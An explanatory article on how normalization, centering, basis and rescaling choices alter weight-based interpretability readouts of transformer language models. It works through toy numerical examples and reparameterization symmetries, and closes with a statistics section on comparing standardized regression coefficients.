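# How normalization choices change conclusions in weight-based interpretability readouts

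## What is a weight-based readout, and where do normalization choices enter it?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, which are large matrices of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how those weights produce the predictions. Many researchers run the model on text and record its internal activity. Others multiply weight matrices together, without running the model, and look for the largest entries in the product. They may conclude from these entries that a certain neuron promotes words about journalism, or that a component in an early layer feeds a particular component several layers later.

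A weight-based readout is a ranking or score computed from a model's parameters without running the model on text. Before comparing scores, a researcher has to make several normalization choices: whether to divide by the lengths of the vectors, whether to subtract an average, which coordinates to use, and what to count as a large score. These choices can change which items rank highest, and people usually look at only the top ten or twenty.

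### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model widely used in this research because it is small and public, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its embedding matrix holds a vector of 768 numbers for each token. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later component reads from and adds to.

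*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is largely responsible for the residual stream's central place in the field. Components only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the token's embedding plus everything that earlier components added. The unembedding matrix converts the final stream vector into logits, one score for each candidate next token. Each token has its own unembedding vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final stream vector. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities.

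Each layer between the embedding and the unembedding has a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head uses four matrices to move information from one token position to another. The query and key matrices produce a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position so far, and the dot products of the query with the keys determine how much attention each position gets. The value and output matrices determine what information the head moves. Elhage and colleagues multiply each pair into a single matrix. The query-key (QK) matrix maps two stream vectors to an attention score, and the output-value (OV) matrix maps the stream vector at the source position to what the head adds at the destination.

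Each neuron in an MLP takes the dot product of the stream with its input vector, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds its output vector, scaled by that function's output, to the stream. Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two input vectors and multiplies the two results. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes this arrangement in detail.

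Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train a second, wider network to find cleaner units, called features. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a few active features at a time. A transcoder learns to imitate a whole MLP, also with few active features, and a crosscoder learns features that span several layers or models. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give each feature two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the output when active. These networks are trained on the model's activity on text, so their vectors depend on text indirectly, but computing a readout requires only the trained vectors.

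| Component | Reads the stream with | Writes to the stream with |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (takes tokens) | one vector per token |
| Attention head | query, key and value matrices | output matrix |
| MLP neuron | input vector or vectors | output vector |
| Transcoder feature | encoder vector | decoder vector |
| Unembedding | one vector per token | (gives logits) |

### Multiply, score, sort

A readout multiplies an entry from the right-hand column of that table by a middle-column entry from later in the model. Elhage and colleagues call the product a virtual weight because it acts as a direct connection between two components, however many layers lie between them. The researcher then turns the product into one score per item, sorts the items by score and reads the highest-ranked ones.

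The most familiar readout lists the tokens that a neuron or feature promotes. Multiplying the vector it writes by the unembedding matrix gives one number per token. Avrahamy and colleagues follow the standard reading, in which the highest numbers mark the tokens that the neuron promotes most and the lowest mark those it suppresses. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the same operation for stream vectors, attention heads, neurons and features, and gives "press", "news" and "media" as a typical cluster that a neuron boosts.

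The trick also works on the input side. Multiplying the embedding matrix by a neuron's input vector shows how much each token would excite or inhibit the neuron directly. For features, Dunefsky and colleagues call this list a de-embedding. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were oglu, owsky, zyk, chenko and kowski, and they concluded that the feature responds to Polish surnames. (The ending oglu is Turkish and chenko Ukrainian, so the label is a little narrower than the list.)

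To measure the connection between two features, a researcher takes the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. This number, called a virtual weight, is fixed after training. Multiplying it by the earlier feature's activation on a given text gives that feature's direct contribution to the later one. Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether they could interpret features without looking at the text that activated them. Using de-embeddings, virtual weights and activation strengths, they guessed that one feature in GPT-2 small fires on semicolons inside parenthetical citations, and they confirmed the guess by checking the examples that activated it most strongly. Large virtual weights can mislead, because some are interference weights, which are side effects of packing many features into few dimensions.

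Attention heads need an extra step. Both sides are matrices, so the product is a matrix too, and somebody has to boil it down to one number. Elhage and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and divide by the norms of the two factors:

composition score = ‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

Here W_OV belongs to the earlier head and W_QK to the later one, and the score measures how much the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. Variants of the score do the same for queries and values. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the score linked a head that attends to the previous token with induction heads. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) extends the same formula to every eligible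 pair of writer and reader in a model, including neurons and embeddings, which gives about 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small.

### Scale, basis and baseline

With lists that long, small decisions about scoring matter a good deal. They fall into three groups.

The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. A researcher can keep the lengths in the score or divide them out, and the two scores can rank the same items differently. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) compares the direction each neuron responds to, averaged over sample inputs, with the vector that neuron writes. The dot product and the cosine gave different rankings. The paper keeps the lengths because its scores are meant to add up to a property of the whole layer, and cosines do not.

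In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compared the composition score for attention heads with a measure of how much two heads' subspaces overlap, ignoring how strongly the heads use each direction. Over all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the rank correlations between the two measures were between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 percent on either measure, they fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that drop comes from selecting pairs that score high on at least one measure, which itself lowers the correlation. Even so, the choice of measure matters for anyone who reads only the top twenty pairs.

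Sometimes no scale is obviously right, as with QK weights. Softmax runs separately for each query, so attention scores for two different query tokens have no common zero point. Elhage and colleagues note that QK weights are not comparable between query vectors and say they see no clearly correct way to normalize them.

**Basis and inner product.** The 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small's residual stream mean nothing individually. One could rotate the stream together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave as before. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis. Rotation also preserves dot products and cosines, but these measures treat all directions equally, while the unembedding amplifies some more than others. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses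 the singular value decomposition, which splits the unembedding into perpendicular directions and gives an amplification factor for each. Because two steps of equal length in the stream can move the logits by very different amounts, a researcher who wants to call two vectors "similar" or "long" has to choose whether to measure them in the stream or in the logits. Some researchers also change the space itself, as Oh and colleagues do when they compute token lists from the full unembedding and again after removing its strongest one, four or eight directions.

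A score also needs a **baseline**, meaning a zero point and a standard for what counts as large. For tokens, the usual zero point is the average token, set by subtracting the mean unembedding vector before scoring. For heads, Elhage and colleagues subtract the average composition score of random matrices of the same shapes. Wang derives an exact chance level for the squared score, which averages 1/d when one side has a random orientation, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. In GPT-2 small, that corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

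Another option is to compare each score with the rest of the list. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this in WeightLens, a method that chains several of the readouts above to describe transcoder features. WeightLens keeps a token only if its score stands out from the others by at least 4 standard deviations in GPT-2, or 4.5 in two larger models, and uses a threshold of 3 for connections between features. The models don't determine these thresholds. The researchers found that connections that pass the test do not always hold in context, so they run the model on each candidate input token and drop those that don't activate the feature.

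### Three tokens, three winners

A tiny model illustrates how scale and baseline change a list. Its residual stream has two dimensions, its vocabulary has three tokens, and it has no LayerNorm (an operation that rescales the stream before a component reads it). A feature writes the vector (1, 0). The tokens' unembedding vectors are A = (6, 8), B = (1, 0) and C = (5, 4), and their mean is (4, 4).

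| Token | Vector | Dot product | Cosine | Vector minus mean | Dot product after centering | Cosine after centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 8) | 6 | 0.60 | (2, 4) | 2 | 0.45 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | (−3, −4) | −3 | −0.60 |
| C | (5, 4) | 5 | 0.78 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 |

The raw dot product ranks A first. It is the score to use for finding which token's logit rises most when the feature becomes more active. One unit of activation adds 6 to A's logit, 5 to C's and 1 to B's. If the three tokens started out equally likely, that unit would change their probabilities to about 73 percent for A, 27 percent for C and half a percent for B.

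Cosine ranks B first because B's vector, though short, points in exactly the same direction as the feature. A's vector has length 10, but most of that length lies along the second coordinate, where the feature has no component. Cosine is useful for finding which token's vector best aligns with the feature, regardless of length, but it is a poor guide to how the feature changes the output. The feature lowers B's probability from 1/3 to 1/200, so someone who read the cosine ranking as a list of promoted tokens would get the feature's effect backwards.

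After subtracting the mean, the cosine ranks C first because C differs from the average token only in the feature's direction. This score is for finding the token most specific to the feature. B now correctly gets a negative score. But C's probability fell from 33 to 27 percent in the calculation above, because A gained much more.

Dividing by the feature's length would not change any of these orders, because that length is the same for every token in the list. The tokens' lengths are the only ones that affect the order here. When a list compares features, the features' lengths affect it too.

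Subtracting the mean without dividing by length does much less. Write f for the feature's vector, u for a token's vector and m for the mean. Then

f · (u − m) = f · u − f · m

and the last term is the same for every token. In the example it equals 4, so the scores 6, 1 and 5 become 2, −3 and 1, and the order A, C, B stays put. The probabilities stay put as well, because softmax ignores a shift that all logits share.

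Centering can change the order when scores are sorted by absolute size. The sizes are 6, 1 and 5 before centering, which puts B last, and 2, 3 and 1 afterward, which puts B first. Researchers sort this way when they want the strongest effects of either sign. Oh and colleagues, for example, pick the sixteen most strongly coupled neurons in each layer by absolute value. Other scores, such as the composition score, have no sign.

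Even with signed scores, centering can change a ranking unless the list ranks tokens for a single feature. Suppose a researcher asks which of two features raises token C more. The first feature still writes (1, 0), and the second writes (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one. Their raw scores for C are 5 and 6.2, so the second feature ranks first. After centering, the scores are 1 and 0.6, so the first feature ranks first. Centering subtracts f · m from each feature's score, which is 4 for the first feature and 5.6 for the second. The second feature mostly raises all three tokens together, which has no effect on the probabilities.

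For the same tokens, the choice of inner product affects whether two features look related. A feature that writes (0, 1) and one that writes (1, 0) have a cosine of zero in the stream, so they look unrelated. But their effects on the centered logits are similar. One changes the centered logits of A, B and C by 4, −4 and 0, the other changes them by 2, −3 and 1, and the cosine between those two lists is 0.94.

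Vector length causes the same problem in real vocabularies. Avrahamy and colleagues, who search for directions with sharply peaked token lists, had to mask "glitch tokens", which models barely encountered in training, because their extreme vector lengths kept skewing the search toward them. Yamagiwa and colleagues met these tokens in GPT-2 small while trying to label each attention head with its most characteristic tokens. They projected every token's unembedding vector onto the 64-dimensional subspace that a head reads or writes, and ranked the tokens by the length of the projection, an unsigned score. They compared four ways of preparing the vectors. With raw vectors, the score had an average rank correlation of 0.73 with the token's original vector length, so tokens with long vectors tended to rank high for every head. Many of these tokens were very rare, including glitch tokens such as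 SolidGoldMagikarp. The correlation was 0.61 with centering alone, −0.39 with division by length alone, and −0.15 with centering followed by division.

They chose to center the tokens' vectors first and then divide by length. The vectors share a large common component, with an average cosine of 0.52 to the mean vector. Dividing by length before removing that component nearly erased the relation between a token's vector and a fixed term in its logit that tracks how likely the token is in general. Centering first preserved the relation. They wanted to keep uninterpretable tokens off the top of the lists, which makes sense for labelling heads, but a researcher studying what a head does to rare tokens would have reason not to divide by length.

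## Which changes of scale and basis leave the model's outputs unchanged?

Some normalization choices depend on what a researcher wants to know, such as whether to divide by token length when labelling heads, while others depend on the model. Many different settings of a transformer's weight matrices give exactly the same next-token probabilities on every input. Changing from one such setting to another is a function-preserving reparameterization, and many researchers call the freedom to do this gauge freedom, a term from physics. If a readout changes under such a reparameterization, the change reflects which of the equivalent settings was used, not a difference in the model's behavior.

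### Inside an attention head

Let x be the stream vector at the current position and y the vector at an earlier one, both after normalization. With W_Q for the query matrix and W_K for the key matrix, a head's attention score is:

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

Multiplying W_Q by a positive number c and dividing W_K by c leaves the attention score unchanged, because the two factors cancel in (c W_Q x) · (W_K y / c). Any query and key biases must be scaled by the same factors as their matrices. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, derives this rescaling and several of those below to test whether they change gradient-based rankings of heads.

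Rankings by weight norm can change under rescalings that leave the model's outputs unchanged. Suppose head 1 has query and key norms of 4 and 1, and head 2 has 3 and 2. If attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, doubling head 2's query matrix and halving its key matrix doesn't change the outputs. But it raises head 2's query norm from 3 to 6, so head 2 now ranks above head 1 by query norm.

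| | Query norm | Key norm | Product of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Head 2, before | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Head 2, after | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Before the change, head 1 had the larger query norm and head 2 had the larger key norm. After it, head 2 has the larger query norm and the two key norms are equal. Both heads still attend to the same tokens with the same strength.

The value and output matrices can be rescaled in the same way. The head adds W_O W_V y to the stream, weighted by attention, so multiplying W_V by c and dividing W_O by c leaves the head's output unchanged.

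Scaling is the simplest change that leaves the outputs the same. More generally, any invertible matrix G can multiply a head's queries if the inverse of its transpose multiplies the keys. Another invertible matrix can multiply the values if the output matrix is multiplied by its inverse. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives both changes for every head. The second change can mix the columns of a head's output matrix, so a list of the tokens promoted by one column depends on an arbitrary choice of basis. Neither change affects the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V (the QK and OV matrices), which is a good reason to multiply each pair before interpreting the weights. For a plain multi-head attention layer, *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) shows that these changes, together with reordering the heads, make up the whole symmetry group.

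For a head with D dimensions in a stream of E dimensions, G has D² free entries, compared with 2DE query and key weights. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, points out that the free share is 1/(2H) when H heads divide the stream's dimensions equally. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads per layer, this is only about 4 percent of the query and key weights, but the choice of G can still put the heads in any order by query norm.

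Newer architectures allow fewer of these changes. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position, and G has to commute with those rotations. G can therefore rotate queries and keys only within each two-dimensional plane (*GaugeQuant*, 2026). It can still scale all the planes by a single number or scale each one separately. For a head of dimension 64, this cuts the number of free parameters in G from 4,096 to 64. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so the whole group has to use the same c. The reversal in the example would need two heads from different groups.

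Some models normalize each query and key vector before the dot product. Doubling W_Q alone, or otherwise changing its scale, then has no effect on the outputs except through a tiny constant in the normalization. In those models, even the norm of the QK product is arbitrary.

### Gated neurons and learned features

A gated neuron has a gate vector g, an up vector u and a down vector d. It adds

σ(g · x) (u · x) d

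to the stream, where σ is the nonlinear function. Since σ acts only on the gate, u can grow by a factor c while d shrinks by the same factor. Kim uses positive values of c, but the algebra also holds for c = −1, and that case matters more for token lists. It flips the sign of d, so the tokens at the top of the neuron's list move to the bottom and the suppressed tokens become the promoted ones. The down vector alone therefore can't tell a researcher which end of the list the neuron promotes. That also depends on whether u · x is positive or negative on the inputs that open the gate.

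Rescaling the input vector of a GPT-2 neuron changes the model's outputs. The neuron's nonlinear function, GELU, doesn't double its output when its input doubles, so no rescaling of the output vector can compensate. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, so its input vector can be multiplied by any positive c if its output vector is divided by c. Rotating the neurons of a layer among themselves changes the outputs in all these designs, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. *GaugeQuant* notes that the weights cannot fully absorb such a rotation in the MLP's hidden layer. Reordering the neurons leaves the outputs unchanged.

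The ReLU case also covers many sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A feature with encoder vector e, bias b and decoder vector d has activation ReLU(e · x + b) and writes that activation times d. Multiplying e and b by a positive c and dividing d by c leaves what the feature writes unchanged, but changes its virtual weights. If two earlier features have virtual weights of 0.5 and 0.4 onto a later one, doubling the first feature's activation and halving its decoder vector lowers its weight to 0.25 and reverses their order. Multiplying each virtual weight by the earlier feature's activation cancels the effect of this rescaling. The later feature's encoder can still be rescaled, so comparing the inputs of two different later features requires another convention.

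People who train these networks often fix each decoder vector's length at one, which sets the scale by convention. In top-k designs, where only the k largest activations count, rescaling one feature doesn't preserve the model's function, because the enlarged feature would push out others.

### Rotating the stream

RMSNorm divides the stream vector by the root-mean-square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Suppose a researcher first folds the gains into the weight matrices that take the normalized vector as input. The researcher can then choose any rotation matrix R and apply the following steps.

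1. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream, including the embedding, with RW. The stream is a sum of what components write, so it changes from x to Rx at every depth.
2. Leave RMSNorm as it is. Rotation preserves length, so the divisor is the same and RMSNorm(Rx) = R · RMSNorm(x).
3. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ. It now computes WRᵀR · RMSNorm(x), and RᵀR is the identity.

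*ARO* (2026) describes this coupled rotation of all the weights that read from or write to the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried it on a trained 200-million-parameter model whose normalization had a single learned scale instead of separate gains. Random rotations barely changed the model's test loss of about 3.02 nats.

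The residual stream can be rescaled as well as rotated. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) includes multiplying everything that components write to the stream by a common factor, which RMSNorm then divides out. All OV norms grow by that factor, so their order doesn't change. In practice, the model's outputs are only approximately unchanged, because real implementations add a small constant to the divisor.

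LayerNorm also subtracts the mean coordinate, which removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, ..., 1). Only rotations and reflections that map this direction to itself or its negative leave the outputs unchanged, because any others make LayerNorm remove the wrong component. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes LayerNorm as centering followed by RMSNorm and absorbs the centering into earlier matrices. The rewritten model has the same outputs, and any rotation preserves them.

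Without folding, far fewer changes of basis leave the outputs unchanged, because a rotation mixes coordinates that have different gains. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that the only allowed changes in typical RMSNorm models are then reordering the coordinates and flipping the signs of individual coordinates. In LayerNorm models, all the signs must flip together, because flipping just one would change the mean. Sweeney applied random allowed changes to seven models, and no logit moved by more than 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed logits by as much as 105.8.

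Cain (2026) argues in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that hidden vectors are defined only up to any invertible linear map, including maps that stretch some directions more than others. If the next layer computes Wh, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the result unchanged. Such a stretch does change cosines. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, they moved by 0.13 on average while every prediction stayed the same. The lists of ten nearest neighbors before and after the change had a Jaccard overlap (shared items divided by all distinct items) of 0.72. Cain describes this as 28 percent of neighbors changing, but it corresponds to about 1.6 replacements per list of ten. In a small image classifier, a stronger stretch changed the single nearest neighbor in 37 percent of cases.

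The argument holds for those networks, where only a linear map reads the hidden vector, but not for a transformer's residual stream. For example, a map that doubles the first coordinate takes (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have equal lengths, to vectors of lengths 2 and 1. The normalization then divides them by different amounts, and no fixed reading matrix can undo that for all inputs. Cain mentions residual paths and normalization as possible complications but did not test a transformer. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also introduce the problem in terms of arbitrary full-rank transformations, though their experiments use only rotations. Inside a transformer, any invertible linear map is allowed within attention heads that have no rotary embeddings, and between values and outputs generally. In the residual stream, after folding, the only changes that leave the outputs the same are rotations, reflections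 and a common scale, all of which preserve cosines.

### Shifting the unembedding

Adding the same vector v to every token's unembedding vector changes every logit by the same amount, v · n, where n is the normalized final stream vector, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. Centering is the case where v is the negative of the mean unembedding vector. In the three-token example, centering changed the sign of token B's cosine with the feature. A large enough v would bring the cosine between any two tokens' vectors close to 1.

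GPT-2 doesn't strictly have this symmetry. It uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so adding v would also change the input embeddings. Once a researcher gives the unembedding its own copy of the matrix, the shift leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

Softmax has the same effect within attention. A bias on the keys adds the same constant to all the scores for a given query, so it doesn't change where the head attends. Morrow notes that some attention biases are redundant for similar reasons. With rotary embeddings, a bias added before the rotation does matter, because its contribution varies with position.

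### Which readouts survive

The table applies when gains have been folded and, for LayerNorm models, the all-ones component has been removed from the vectors. "Same" means the number itself is unchanged. The heads column covers both scaling and mixing by an invertible matrix.

| Readout | Rescale or mix inside a head | Rescale a gated neuron | Rotate the stream | Shift the unembedding | Rescale a feature |
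|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of W_Q, W_K, W_V or W_O alone | changes | same | same | same | same |
| Norm of a QK or OV product | same | same | same | same | same |
| Eigenvalues of an OV product | same | same | same | same | same |
| Cosine between two stream vectors or feature directions | same | same | same | same | same |
| Cosine between a stream vector and a token's unembedding vector | same | same | same | changes | same |
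| A gated neuron's dot product with a token | same | changes, even in sign | same | changes | same |
| Largest coordinates of a stream vector | same | same | changes | same | same |
| Virtual weight between two features | same | same | same | same | changes |

Most entries follow directly from the derivations, but the eigenvalues need one more step. Rotating the stream turns an OV matrix M into RMRᵀ. Since Rᵀ is the inverse of R, this is the same linear map in new coordinates, so its eigenvalues are the same. If a researcher multiplies in the embedding and unembedding before computing eigenvalues, to get a token-by-token matrix, the unembedding shift can change them. The composition score uses only QK and OV products, so none of the transformations in the table's columns change it, and a common scale on the stream also cancels out.

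As in the three-token example, the unembedding shift can change how neurons rank for a given token, but not how tokens rank for a given neuron. Centering the unembedding removes this ambiguity by fixing a particular v, but it does not determine the gated neuron's own scale.

The entries marked "changes" show which scores depend on more than the function the model computes, meaning the map from input text to probabilities. A score that depended only on this function would be the same for any two sets of weights that compute it. Head 2's query norm is 3 in one set and 6 in the other, so anyone who wants to use it has to say what it is supposed to measure beyond the function.

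Passing every column proves less, because a readout can pass them all and still describe nothing that the model does. For example, a ReLU neuron that never activates can have any output vector, and its token list would still be the same after a rotation of the residual stream.

### Scale changes that vary with depth

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) applies the same argument to a rescaling that differs from layer to layer. The paper uses the Jacobian lens, which gives one matrix per layer describing how a small change in the stream at that layer affects the final stream, averaged over inputs. Mazaheri argues that the sizes of these matrices, which one might want to compare across layers, have no meaning for the function the model computes.

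Multiplying the residual stream after each layer by a positive number a, which can differ between layers, leaves the model's outputs unchanged if the blocks are adjusted to match. Each block reads the stream through a normalization that removes scale, so it receives the same input as before. The rescaled network multiplies the block's output by the incoming stream's a, then multiplies the whole sum, including the part carried over from earlier layers, by the ratio of the new a to the previous one. The final normalization removes the last factor, so the logits stay the same. Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B with a equal to 1 below layer 20 and 2 from there on. No logit changed by more than 0.000014, but the average diagonal entry of the lens matrix at layer 19 exactly doubled.

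An ordinary transformer does not have this freedom, because it adds each block's output to an unscaled copy of the residual stream, and no parameter multiplies that copy to absorb the ratio. If it did, no comparison of OV norms between an early and a late layer would be a fact about the function. Mazaheri acknowledges this limit and claims only that the second network computes the same function, which is a legitimate standard if the question is about the function and not about this architecture.

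Most weight-based readouts are meant to describe weights within a given architecture. Two components that write to the same stream have their outputs added together, so the ratio of their lengths helps determine which one dominates the sum. With the architecture fixed, no change of scale or basis that preserves the model's outputs alters the ratio of two OV norms, unless the model has further normalization on those paths. The ratio is therefore well defined, but it is a poor measure of effect because the next component divides the stream by its length before using it. A vector of length 5 is a tenth as long as a stream of length 50, but only a hundredth as long as a stream of length 500.

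### What training settles

The trained weights are one of the equivalent settings, and training didn't pick that setting at random. A quantity that fails every test in the table can therefore still carry information about how training produced the network.

In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream regularly take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the basis were arbitrary, large features would spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found outliers in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model. They also measured kurtosis, a statistic for heavy tails that should be about 3 if features point in random directions. The kurtosis was far above 3, and fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations. A basis that stands out in this way is called privileged.

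Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested whether LayerNorm caused the outliers by replacing it with a rotation-invariant version, but the outliers remained. They then trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers' computations. In this model, the stream's kurtosis was about 3, and the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates where the layers computed. When they used a different rotation at every read and write, the tails nearly vanished. Both models trained as well as the original, so the transformer didn't need the privileged basis. They provisionally attributed the privileged basis to Adam, the standard optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so depends on the coordinates that store the weights. The follow-up *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that if the parameters are rotated before training and rotated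 back afterward, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this inside attention heads by training pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair computed the same function at the start but had differently rotated query and key matrices, and they saw the same data in the same order. With gradient descent, the pairs stayed as close as rounding error allowed. With Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end their QK products differed by 56 percent. The initial choice of coordinates therefore changed the trained QK product, even though it had no effect on the initial function and the QK product passes every column of the table.

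This is good evidence that training can leave a trace in a basis, but much weaker evidence that single coordinates have a meaning a person could name. *S2D* (2026) cites earlier work in which rotating the basis removed the outliers without reducing performance, which suggests that the outliers are mostly a by-product.

Coordinates are more useful for comparing models that share a training history. Sweeney matched coordinates between Qwen2.5-1.5B and a version trained further on mathematics, and 96 percent matched the coordinate at the same index. Between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate pretraining runs, only 15 of 1,536 coordinates had a match that held up across four sets of prompts.

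Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favors paired matrices with equal norms. For example, the squares of head 2's norms of 3 and 2 add to 13, but rescaling the norms to 6 and 1 raises the sum to 37. Kim found that the norms of paired matrices in eight public models differed by less than a factor of 1.5. In such models, ranking heads by query norm will often give nearly the same order as ranking by the product of both norms, although heads with close scores can still swap places. However, software that compresses models for deployment sometimes rescales paired matrices or rotates the stream, so a downloaded model may no longer have the coordinates that training gave it.

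Some models are now trained mainly with Muon instead of Adam. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that a variant of Muon trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Muon adjusts the update to a weight matrix as a whole, and Singh shows that it respects the rotations that Adam does not. Muon usually leaves the embeddings to Adam, so the residual stream could still have a privileged basis, but findings about outlier coordinates in Adam-trained models need to be checked again in Muon-trained ones.

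## What has statistics learned about comparing effects measured on different scales?

Rescaling head 2's query matrix doubled its norm without changing what the model does. Regression slopes also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) gives a slope of 0.024 for the logarithm of men's earnings on their height in inches, and 1,549 with height in miles. Statisticians and social scientists have argued since at least the 1950s about how to compare such numbers, and much of their work applies to weights too.

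### Slopes in standard deviations

A linear regression predicts an outcome from one or more predictors. A predictor's slope is the expected change in the outcome when that predictor rises by one unit and the others stay put. To get rid of the units, many researchers re-express the slope in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely a variable spreads around its average:

standardized coefficient = slope × (SD of the predictor / SD of the outcome)

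With a single predictor, the standardized regression coefficient equals the correlation. In *When correlations go bad*, Baguley uses an American sample in which each extra inch of height is associated with $1,256 more in earnings. The standardized coefficient is 0.24, so people one standard deviation (SD) taller earn 0.24 SDs more on average. Baguley points out that anyone can see why $1,256 an inch might matter, while 0.24 is hard to judge without knowing both SDs.

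People standardize anyway, because predictors rarely share a unit. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, invents a regression in which each apple eaten per week lowers a person's yearly doctor visits by 1.5 and each orange lowers them by 0.25. Apples have the larger effect per piece. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, oranges have the larger effect per dollar, because a dollar spent on oranges prevents 5 visits and a dollar spent on apples prevents 3. Both comparisons make sense because both fruits can be measured in pieces or in dollars. King then adds a third predictor, how beneficial the person thinks doctors are on a scale from 1 to 10, with a slope of 2. This rating has no such unit in common with the fruit. King argues that standardizing adds no information, so it cannot create a basis for comparison where none existed.

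### The same slope in two populations

The more damaging objection is that a standardized coefficient mixes the effect with the spread of the sample. Suppose an extra weekly hour of tutoring raises a test score by 2 points in both North and South. Everything else that affects scores is unrelated to tutoring and scatters them with an SD of 2 points, called the residual SD. In North, tutoring hours have an SD of 1, and in South they have an SD of 3. The variance of the scores (the square of their SD) is the variance due to tutoring plus the residual variance:

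- North: 2² × 1² + 2² = 8, so the SD is 2.83 and the standardized coefficient is 2 × 1 / 2.83 = 0.71.
- South: 2² × 3² + 2² = 40, so the SD is 6.32 and the standardized coefficient is 2 × 3 / 6.32 = 0.95.

An hour of tutoring has the same benefit in both places. Two more populations show how much the coefficient can differ from the effect.

| Population | Slope | SD of tutoring | Residual SD | Standardized coefficient |
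|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| South | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.95 |
| East | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 |
| West | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.45 |

Tutoring works half as well in East as in North, but East has the larger coefficient. West differs from North only in how much other factors affect scores, and its coefficient is much smaller than North's.

King illustrates this with three observations, in which the predictor is 2, 4 and 4 and the outcome is 5, 5 and 6. The slope is 0.25 and the standardized coefficient is 0.50. Adding a fourth observation, with a predictor of 20 and an outcome of 9.5, leaves the slope at 0.25 because the new point lies on the fitted line, but it raises the standardized coefficient to 0.98.

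Sampling a narrower range of the predictor lowers the correlation. Baguley simulated 500 participants with a correlation of 0.82 between two variables, then kept only the 100 in the middle of the predictor's range. Among those 100, the correlation was 0.19. In simple cases like this one, the narrower range makes the slope estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

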